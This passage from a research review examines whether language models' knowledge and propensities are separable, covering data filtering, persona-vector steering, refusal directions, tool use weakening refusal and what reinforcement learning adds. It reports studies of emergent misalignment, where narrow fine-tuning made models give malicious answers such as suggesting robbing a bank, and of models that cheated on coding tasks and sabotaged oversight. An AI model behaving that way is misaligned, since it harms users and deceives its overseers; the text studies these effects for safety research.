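Rathi and Radford come close to showing this. They gave their filtered models ordinary chat training, asked them common health questions, and used another language model to judge the replies. The models still answered, but mostly wrongly. One reply described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another said dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. The token-filtered models scored 10 to 20 times lower than an ordinary model on correctness, and three to four times lower on relevance and coherence.

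If relevance measures trying, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, the drop in relevance means these models tried less often as well as succeeding less often. But a model that doesn't know what a cyst is will struggle to write anything relevant about one, even if it tries to answer the question. Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts might distinguish a lack of trying from a lack of knowledge, but Rathi and Radford did not run it.

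The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues do not measure willingness either. Their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could still read and use such material. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the evaluators scored the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the model had no way to decline.

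Rathi and Radford did go on to train their chat models to refuse health questions. Together with the earlier results, this gives all four combinations of knowledge and refusal:

| | Read medical text in pretraining | Medical tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat training only | Answers, more often correctly | Answers, mostly wrongly |
| Further training to refuse | Refuses some health questions | Refuses about twice as often |

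Neither kind of model became noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a subject without having the knowledge needed to answer them.

The filtered model may do this differently, however. Probes on its activations could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as probes on an ordinary model's, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. An ordinary model would need some other cue, because it has seen plenty of medical text. Rathi and Radford did not test how much medical ability the ordinary model kept after it learned to refuse, although the research on wrappers suggests that it would have kept most of it.

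Together, these results are good evidence that knowledge and willingness can vary independently, and that developers can change either one by choosing what data to train on and when. This justifies measuring them separately.

The results are much weaker evidence about where either one is located. HM and KF each had a working brain before part of it was damaged, and the damage was a clue to how the brain was organised. A filtered model is a different network trained without certain text, rather than one that has lost a part. It would lack the filtered knowledge regardless of whether knowledge and refusal normally occupy separate neurons or share all of them. The refusing models could likewise resemble either the gated toy network or the blended one. Even two opposite kinds of damage to a single network would not settle the question, because Plaut showed a double dissociation in a network without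 separable parts.

A more informative experiment would start with one fully trained model that correctly answers questions about a subject. Researchers would make one copy refuse those questions while keeping its knowledge, and remove the knowledge from another copy that still attempts to answer. They would then compare which neurons and directions had changed in each. Yang, Kim and colleagues' method for erasing facts might produce the second copy, but so far they have measured only how accurate the answers are, not how often the model attempts one.

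## Whether propensities have parts of their own in the network

Interpretability researchers can change a propensity inside a trained network and check whether its capabilities remain. Character traits suit this experiment because they can affect replies on almost any subject. A model can explain the tides cheerfully, rudely or with invented facts, and its knowledge of them may be the same each time.

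### Persona vectors and what they cost

In 2025, Chen and co-authors (a different Chen from the one whose team retrained output layers) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the method and test it on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Researchers write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for a trait, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and the other asks for neutral behaviour. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, and the researchers average its activations over the replies:

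v = (average activation in replies with the trait) − (average activation in neutral replies)

To change the trait, they add αv to the activations while the model writes, much as Srivastav did with the language direction. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as a way to monitor and control character traits without retraining the model.

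If traits are separate from capabilities, changing α should change the trait without changing test scores. Izawa and colleagues tried this with six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that MMLU scores held up when the researchers steered models along moral directions.

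As Izawa and colleagues increased the strength of the same steering towards a trait, the model's text became much less coherent. Its MMLU scores stayed steady even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Writing coherently is also a capability, so a stable multiple-choice score doesn't show that the steering left capabilities in general intact.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found a much larger cost. They used a commercial tool that steers a model by changing several features from a sparse autoencoder at once. They asked for 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, while the model answered 171 MMLU questions and wrote out its reasoning. Another model scored how well each reply showed the behaviour and how coherent it was. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights:

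| Method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for the behaviour | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Steering | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Prompting and steering | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |

Sprejer and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy more to the steering method than to the behaviours, because prompting for the same behaviours didn't reduce accuracy. Prompting also changed behaviour much less, so this comparison doesn't show that behaviour can change a lot without a loss of accuracy. The bottom row is better evidence. Adding a prompt to the steering changed behaviour further, yet the model got more answers right, so the loss can't depend only on how much behaviour changes. However, this evidence comes from one model. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the combination changed behaviour less than steering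 alone did.

One possible reason the two studies disagree about MMLU is that Sprejer and colleagues had the models reason in writing, which gives incoherent text more chance to spoil the answer. In their data, less coherent replies were also less accurate.

### Traits that steering barely changes

Both studies looked at a small number of behaviours. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied persona vectors to 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each trait showed in the replies. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it, steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10, and intractable if it started low and hardly moved.

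Steering worked best on behaviour the models don't normally show, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. All nine "agentic" traits, including resourcefulness, curiosity and pursuit of goals, were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues conclude that these traits are part of how the models work by default, not separable dimensions of style.

Their experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. They only added each trait's vector, and a trait that already scores 80 out of 100 has little room to rise. Subtracting the vector would be a better test. If resourcefulness fell while skill at the task stayed the same, resourcefulness would have a separable direction after all. But resourcefulness and skill would be hard to score independently, since a judge who reads an incompetent plan will probably not call it resourceful.

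Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at a time, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In some pairs, traits that could each be steered alone both became much weaker when steered together. Even if traits can be separated from knowledge, they may therefore not be separable from one another.

### Three attention heads

A persona vector is a direction, and many parts of the network may contribute to it. Izawa and colleagues looked for the parts that do. The attention part of each layer consists of heads, units that work in parallel and each bring in different information from other tokens. In both models, the persona vector changed sharply at one layer and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, the same three heads contributed most to all six traits.

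Steering only these heads strengthened the traits with less damage to the prose. Izawa and colleagues calculated that, in the Qwen model, steering the layer's combined output could reach an average humour score of 17.8 while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. Steering the three heads could reach 60.7 under the same condition. This is further evidence that much of the damage from steering comes from the method used.

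They also switched heads off while a system prompt asked the Qwen model to show a trait. The trait score dropped sharply when they switched off the most influential heads in three layers, one layer after another, but not when they switched off random heads. Coherence and MMLU scores held steady throughout. Instruction-following scores also held steady with heads off in only the first two layers.

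Of the results on character, this one comes closest to showing that a propensity has its own components. Six traits depend on the same few heads, which goes beyond a single dissociation and is the sort of shared property that Khalidi's standard for a real kind requires. But all six traits are ways of talking, so the heads may affect style rather than propensity in general. Izawa and colleagues did not test whether the heads affect, for example, a model's habit of answering in English or its willingness to take risks.

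Another limitation of the removal test is that the system prompt asked for the trait, so switching off the heads may have stopped that request from affecting the reply. The test would then show how a model plays a role but not what gives it its usual character. The steering test avoids this problem by using neutral prompts, but it shows only that the heads can produce a trait, not that the model normally relies on them.

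The experiment also gives only half of a double dissociation, because Izawa and colleagues did not try to impair the model's knowledge or reasoning while leaving its traits unchanged.

Harmful traits were harder to separate from capabilities. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened evil, sycophancy or hallucination, steering the three heads sometimes hurt MMLU and instruction-following scores more than steering the layer's combined output. They conclude that the circuits behind harmful responses partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions. In two larger models, the heads that affected persona were spread over several layers, so their concentration in one layer may be partly a feature of small models.

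### Values of the weights and values of the prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's usual values with values that a prompt requests. It used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including achievement, security and benevolence. A model answered thousands of real users' questions, sometimes with no system prompt and sometimes with one that told it to prioritise a value. For each value, the researchers took the average activation of replies that expressed it and subtracted the average activation of replies that did not. They did this separately for the two conditions, which gave an intrinsic vector from the replies without a system prompt and a prompted vector from the replies with one.

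The intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value pointed in partly similar directions. Han and colleagues then looked for MLP neurons whose outputs contribute to these vectors. They classed a neuron as shared if its output pointed close to the direction common to both vectors, and as unique if it pointed close to the direction that separates one from the other. Under every threshold they tried, shared neurons outnumbered those unique to the intrinsic vector and those unique to the prompted one. They found 5,663 shared neurons with the strictest threshold and 36,929 with the broadest. Amplifying shared neurons also tended to increase expression of the value more than amplifying unique ones.

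To find out what each vector could do without the other, the researchers removed the overlap. For the intrinsic vector, they calculated

v_int⊥ = v_int − [(v_int · v_prompt) / (v_prompt · v_prompt)] × v_prompt

which leaves only the part at right angles to the prompted vector. They treated the prompted vector in the same way. The table gives the average gain in value scores when they steered a Qwen model with each vector:

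| Steering vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire, and the intrinsic vector kept 27%. Han and colleagues infer that the prompted vector contains additional information. But on free-form answers, each kept about half. The prompted vector's advantage may therefore be related to filling in questionnaires, where obeying a system prompt matters more than in conversation.

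Other results support a role for obedience. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector for each of ten values from the prompted vector for the same value. The differences pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, so a large part of what a prompt adds is the same whichever value it requests. Steering along the average difference also made the model better at following instructions unrelated to these values, about grammatical gender in translation, but barely helped with strict formatting tasks that seemed to be beyond the model. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted part changes how a model uses its existing skills and does not create new ones.

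A prompted propensity therefore depends heavily on the weights. When a system prompt tells a model to value security, much of the resulting behaviour comes from neurons that also produce the model's unprompted concern with security, and the prompt adds a general push towards compliance. This helps explain why a persona prompt and fine-tuning on the same description can have similar effects, as Chang and colleagues found for loving answers. Asking whether a prompt masks or replaces a model's usual propensities is also less useful, because the prompt often works by strengthening one of them.

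These results concern the relation between two sources of a propensity. They are less informative about capability, because Han and colleagues chose their steering strength to keep the drop in MMLU scores under five points. Stronger steering increased the expression of values further but also lowered MMLU scores more.

### How one bad habit spreads

Fine-tuning a model for one behavior can reveal which other propensities change with it. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and got the same effect by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained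 on bad car advice included robbing a bank in its suggestions.

The control experiments suggest that training a model to program badly changed its character by making a bad habit more likely, and other bad habits came with it. Training on correct code or correct advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment, so practising the skill did not cause the change. The insecure code also didn't teach GPT-4o anything it couldn't already do, because Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o itself write the examples. The result therefore doesn't show that skill and character are entangled.

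Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

To look for that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran the model on the same test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features of most interest among those whose activity had increased. Then they steered the model with each of these in turn. Ten had strong effects. Strengthening them made the original model misaligned, and weakening them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. One of the most effective, which they called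 "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Further training on only 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

The feature probably comes from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to being an assistant. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved. A search of a million web documents for the likely sources of these features repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination.

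*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests how narrow fine-tuning affects a model's answers to unrelated questions. The fine-tuning shifted activations in overlapping directions whether the prompt came from the training subject or a general test. The model's activations before fine-tuning also helped predict which test questions it would answer badly afterwards.

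Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether different kinds of harmful training affect the same components. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the activations towards a direction for misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If each top five had been a random draw, the expected number in common would have been

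368 × (5/368)³ ≈ 0.001

The draws were not independent, because all three copies started from the same weights. Any heads that already influenced character in the original model could have ranked highest each time. But that would also be a reason to think those heads have a special role.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

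| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned replies, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies did not become less coherent. Each percentage comes from only nine prompts with 16 replies each, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Between 11% and 23% of replies were still misaligned, so other parts of the network must also contribute. Putting the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned copy into another had much the same effect as using the second copy's own outputs, with average recovery between 59% and 119%. The heads therefore seem to do a similar job whatever the subject of the harmful training.

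Together, these studies are good evidence that some propensities share a structure in the network. Different kinds of harmful training strengthen similar features, their effects partly rely on the same heads, and a little harmless training can reverse those effects. But a model's character doesn't vary along a single dimension. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not broad misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found several different features that could cause misalignment.

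There is less evidence that skill and character are entangled. The best comes from Izawa and colleagues, who found that harmful personas overlapped somewhat with reasoning and instruction following. Character can also affect the results of a skill test without sharing any mechanism with skill. For example, a model that has learned to give bad medical advice may do badly on a medical exam even if it can still produce the right answers. To tell which of the two had changed, evaluators would need to separate trying from succeeding, as Harding and Sharadin recommend.

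### Overlap in the weights

A shared direction in the activations need not depend on a separate group of weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) tested whether safety training changes a part of the weights that other training does not. For each of five models from the Llama and Qwen families, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned one copy of the aligned model on maths problems and another on harmful replies, and compared the changes.

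They measured overlap by taking the main directions of two changes, chosen at right angles to one another within each set:

overlap = (sum of squared cosines between the two sets) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space or if one set's space contains the other's, and 0 if they are completely separate. Two random sets of 100 directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions have an expected overlap of 0.05.

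If the weights had a special region for safety, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both change it, in opposite ways, and maths training should mostly leave it alone. All the overlaps between these changes were above chance, but the largest was between maths training and harmful training. These two may overlap so much partly because both were short rounds of fine-tuning from the same aligned model. That explanation works less well for a second set of models, fine-tuned specifically for safety, in which the largest overlap was between maths training and safety training.

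They also tried to filter out the harm from training on a mixture of one fifth harmful data and four fifths maths. Training on the mixture raised the maths accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 61% to 73%, and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers kept only the part of the change along the top half of the alignment directions, accuracy reached 65% and harmfulness 1.69. Removing the part along the alignment directions also reduced usefulness and harm together, so it did not separate them either. Any training appears to have a large effect along the directions that matter most to alignment.

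This is strong evidence against safety having its own set of weights, at least one that linear methods could find. It is compatible with the weaker claim that the same weights support separate directions in the activations, as in the blended toy network, where training the gate could change the same weights as training the answer.

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked at activations and found that harmful prompts and maths prompts produced broadly overlapping activity. Sometimes two sets of harmful prompts overlapped less with each other than with the maths prompts. But their measure averages over many directions, so it can easily miss one that matters. If two sets of 100 directions have 99 in common and differ completely in the last, their overlap is still 0.99, even if a propensity depends on that last direction.

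### Refusal

For a time, refusal looked like a propensity of this kind. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, describe a 2024 study that linked refusal in chat models to a single direction. Intervening on that direction changed whether the models refused but had little effect on their capabilities. This is good evidence that refusal has a separate direction, but not that it has separate components.

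In four reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found refusal harder to separate from capability. The interventions changed refusal less reliably, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. These models reason in writing before they reply, and the researchers showed that this reasoning affects whether they refuse. Refusal may therefore use some of the same mechanisms as other reasoning, although, as with persona steering, the method may have caused part of the drop in scores.

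There may also be more than one direction for refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found different directions in a Gemma model for refusing harmful requests and for declining questions about itself. The direction for harmful requests also affected how refusals were worded, so it does more than control whether the model refuses. The study tested models from one family, using small sets of prompts.

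Refusal also changes when a model can act on a request as well as talk about it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary conversation with settings in which models could use tools, such as a program that modifies files. All eight models refused harmful requests less often when they had tools and instructions to use them. Their activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but refusal required a stronger signal of harm, so the capability to recognise harm had largely survived while the propensity to refuse had weakened. The models also used partly different neurons to represent harm in the two settings, so a mechanism that researchers identify in conversation may be only part of what governs refusal when the same model uses tools.

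## Knowing how and knowing when: what reinforcement learning adds

To solve a hard maths problem, a model has to choose which steps to take, get each one right, check its work, and go back when an approach fails. Choosing, checking and going back look like habits, and reinforcement learning strengthens them. Training that rewards correct final answers greatly improves scores on maths and programming tests. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new capabilities or strengthens the model's propensity to use those it already has.

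### One success in many attempts

Much of the evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, its pass@k is 1% at k = 1 and about 92% at k = 256. A model that does badly at small k and well at large k seems able to solve the problem but unlikely to do so on any one try.

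Luck can produce the same pattern. Blind guessing among 1,000 possible answers gives a pass@k of about 64% at k = 1,024. This matters in practice because many of these studies use the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Evaluators can guard against lucky guesses by reading the solutions, or by using programming problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

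Two models' averages over many problems can also cross as k grows. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, while another solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Their averages are 2% and 54% at k = 1, and 99% and 60% at k = 256.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did much better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from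 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Guessing doesn't seem to explain the result. For each model, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The same crossover appeared in programming.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but does not add new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger teacher's written reasoning scored higher than its base model across the whole range of k.

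It is tempting to say that reinforcement learning changed only the models' propensities. But the orthodox analysis of capability requires reliable success, and a model that is right once in a hundred attempts isn't reliable. Whether it can become so without any change to its weights depends on the task. In programming, a system could draw 256 samples, run the tests on each, and submit one that passes. For a maths problem with no answer key, nobody would know which of the 256 answers to keep. The base model then has the right answer somewhere in its output distribution but no way to deliver it, and training that raises the probability from 1% to 90% supplies something that more sampling would not. (Whether the choice of k makes the distinction observer-relative is a separate matter.)

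### New skills from old ones

Other researchers have looked for cases in which reinforcement learning extends what a model can do even at large k. The most promising cases involve combining skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and co-authors (2025) in which models first learned functions such as f and g separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)), which they had not practised before, and they could use what they had learned about combining functions in new settings.

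In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target number using each given number once. For example, given 4, 3, 2 and 2, a player can make 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The researchers removed from the training data all puzzles built on the pattern A/B + C, including longer ones such as A/B + C + D. A small Qwen model learned to use these patterns anyway. Before training, it could already write all of them, but very rarely wrote one for a puzzle that the pattern would solve, even with 512 times the training budget. Park and colleagues suggest that the base model had little or no skill at telling when to use them.

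In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the skills were recalling facts from the weights and reading facts from the prompt. The researchers invented thousands of biographies and asked questions that required both skills, such as the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new editor. One model first learned the two skills separately. After reinforcement learning on the combined questions, it stayed well ahead of its earlier version even at k = 512. Another model first learned to answer the combined questions from worked examples. Reinforcement learning added little to this model, and its earlier version caught up by about k = 32.

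Cheng and colleagues infer that the model with separate skills learned a new strategy through reinforcement learning. The gap at k = 512 is good evidence that training extended the range of questions the model could answer within a realistic number of attempts. It is weaker evidence that the strategy was wholly new, because the model answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions before reinforcement learning.

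Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result in *Select and Improve* that they acknowledge is in tension with what Yuan and co-authors found. They taught a small Qwen model to solve short arithmetic problems in which symbols stood for numbers, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. The model learned to solve these longer chains if its earlier training had included chains of two. If that training had included only single problems, the model did not improve at all, even though it had the skills that each link required.

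### Why some training never starts

A likely reason for the conflict lies in how the training algorithm assigns credit. In GRPO, the algorithm that most of these studies use, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Attempt i gets a reward r_i of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. It makes attempts with a positive A_i more probable and those with a negative A_i less probable. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its A_i is about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every A_i is zero (in practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight will be like this.

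Qu tested how much these rare successes matter. The task was to apply two operations to a string of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so F followed by G turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu trained three small models on each operation until they were almost perfect at both. None of them solved any of the 150 test problems that mixed F and G, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

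Reinforcement learning left the two Qwen models at zero, but it raised a Gemma model's pass@1 to 48%. Before that training, the Gemma model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes seem to have been enough for the training to start working. After Qu showed one of the Qwen models 100 worked examples of mixed problems, it solved 6% of the test problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%.

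Qu concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand, and distinguishes three regimes:

| Regime | Separate skills | Complete solutions | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Turn up in sampling | Makes them more frequent |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Very rare or never seen | Can combine the skills if some attempts succeed |
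| Acquisition-limited | Missing or unreliable | Very rare or never seen | Little, until other training supplies the skills |

On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly observed amplification, and Yuan and co-authors observed a composition-limited model that succeeded often enough to learn. The model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained may have had the skills but succeeded too rarely to learn. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require counting the rare successes in both experiments before training.

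The separate skills are also hard to measure. Some of Qu's models had practised F alone but seen G only in mixed problems. They used G correctly in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to do G by itself. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that testing skills separately improves predictions.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get training started on problems a model never solves. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, compared with 0.5 points below after ordinary reinforcement learning.

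The base models failed on 538 test problems within 256 attempts, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. But the curriculum models failed on 350 problems in total, so they must have failed on about 38 that the base models solved. The teacher's solutions also brought in outside information, so we can't credit the gain to reinforcement learning alone.

### A base model with borrowed timing

Pass@k measures how often a model succeeds but does not show what training changed inside it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) investigated those changes by trying to rebuild a trained model's performance from its base model in four stages.

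They began by sorting the trained model's reasoning into kinds of step. They recorded its activations on hundreds of thousands of reasoning sentences and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on them, with only 5 to 15 features in the versions they selected. Another language model then gave the features labels such as "problem decomposition", "performing calculations" and "answer declaration".

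Next, they looked for a direction in the base model that would produce each kind of step. They gave the base model the trained model's reasoning and noted where it would have chosen a different next token. They then adjusted one vector per kind of step, along with a small network that sets how strongly to add it, so that adding the vector made the base model more likely to choose the trained model's token.

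They then combined the two models into a hybrid. Both models predict each next token from the text so far. If the predictions match, the hybrid writes that token. If they differ, the autoencoder identifies which kind of step is most active in the trained model's activations. The hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model generates the token. For models trained only with reinforcement learning, the hybrid added a vector at about 5% to 12% of tokens.

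Finally, they measured how much of the trained model's advantage the hybrid recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored 61.1%, the trained model 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap between the other two. Average recovery across four models trained with reinforcement learning and three maths tests was 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but that figure matches their data only if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%.

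Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation changes the reasoning itself. Yue and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. Although the average recovery was 76%, the models with 7 and 32 billion weights recovered only about half to 60% of the gap on the two harder tests, so reinforcement learning may have changed something in them that the vectors do not capture. Venhoff and colleagues say the low recovery for distilled models could partly reflect a failure to find good vectors.

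### How much the timing signal carries

The hybrid has to run the fully trained model at every token, so "timing" may include a good deal of the trained model's skill. Suppose the base model is about to write a wrong digit where the trained model would write the right one. Their disagreement triggers the vector for calculation exactly where the error would occur, but only because the trained model has done the arithmetic.

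Sparse steering can in principle carry far more information than a numerical answer needs, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied at so few tokens, could not carry enough to produce correct answers. In a solution of 500 tokens with steering at 10% of them, the trained model makes 50 choices among as many as 15 vectors. Each choice can carry up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, or about 195 bits in all, and the choice of which tokens to steer carries more. An answer between 0 and 999 needs only about 10 bits. The true amount is surely far below this limit, since labels such as "calculation" are an inefficient way to encode a number, but the steering still has ample capacity for hints.

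In two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the tests. In control experiments, using vectors for randomly chosen kinds of step reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions reduced it to −8% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one. With random directions in place of the learned vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model. So the hybrid depends on both the base model's directions and the trained model's choices, but these controls can't show whether the trained model contributes a sense of timing or an ability to notice mistakes. A cleaner test would replace the trained model with a small predictor that is given only the base model's activations.

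Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, nearly removed the timing signal. They froze a model and used reinforcement learning to train one vector, which they added at a single layer for every token. At many layers, this recovered a substantial part of the gain from training the whole model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer recovered more than half of that gain. It mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

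For that model, one opening word accounts for more than a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. Once the model had started in the right way, its own weights determined when it calculated or checked, without any outside signal. The last-layer vector had a much smaller effect on a Llama model. A constant vector can also influence timing indirectly, because its effect depends on what the model is already likely to write.

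This also matters for the hybrid, because Venhoff and colleagues gave their base models a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the trained models' prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the base model starts its answer. The 20% to 28% that remained when the hybrid used the wrong kinds of step roughly indicates how much any push towards reasoning contributes, so most of the recovery seems to need more than such a push.

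### A signal the base model does not act on

Backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, is a good case for studying the difference between having a mechanism and using it at the right time. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied it in a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They gave the distilled model's reasoning to the base model and recorded the base model's activations 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They then computed a direction by taking the average of these activations and subtracting the average over all the reasoning.

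Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made it backtrack much more, as measured by how often it wrote words such as "wait" and "hmm". Adding it to the base model's activations didn't have this effect. A direction derived from the distilled model's own activations was similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.74) and also failed to make the base model backtrack. Apparently the base model already represented something relevant, perhaps a more abstract concept than backtracking, and further training connected that representation to a new behaviour.

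Venhoff and colleagues tested the same pair of models, and their hybrid recovered almost none of the gap. We would expect this if steering can't make the base model backtrack. The two results also complicate the contrast between knowing how and knowing when. The base model had an internal signal that could have indicated when to backtrack, but it apparently lacked the mechanism that turns this signal into backtracking.

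This evidence comes from one distilled model, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning works the same way. Ward and colleagues also found the direction active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and inactive in some where it did. They believe it is one of several signals that contribute to backtracking.

### Propensities as parts of capabilities

Choosing a certain kind of step in a certain situation looks like a propensity. But a model that hardly ever chooses the right step can't solve the problem, so the propensity is part of the ability to solve it.

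A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a problem takes ten steps. At each one, the model chooses the right kind of step with probability q and carries it out correctly with probability r, so

P(solves the problem) = (q × r)^10

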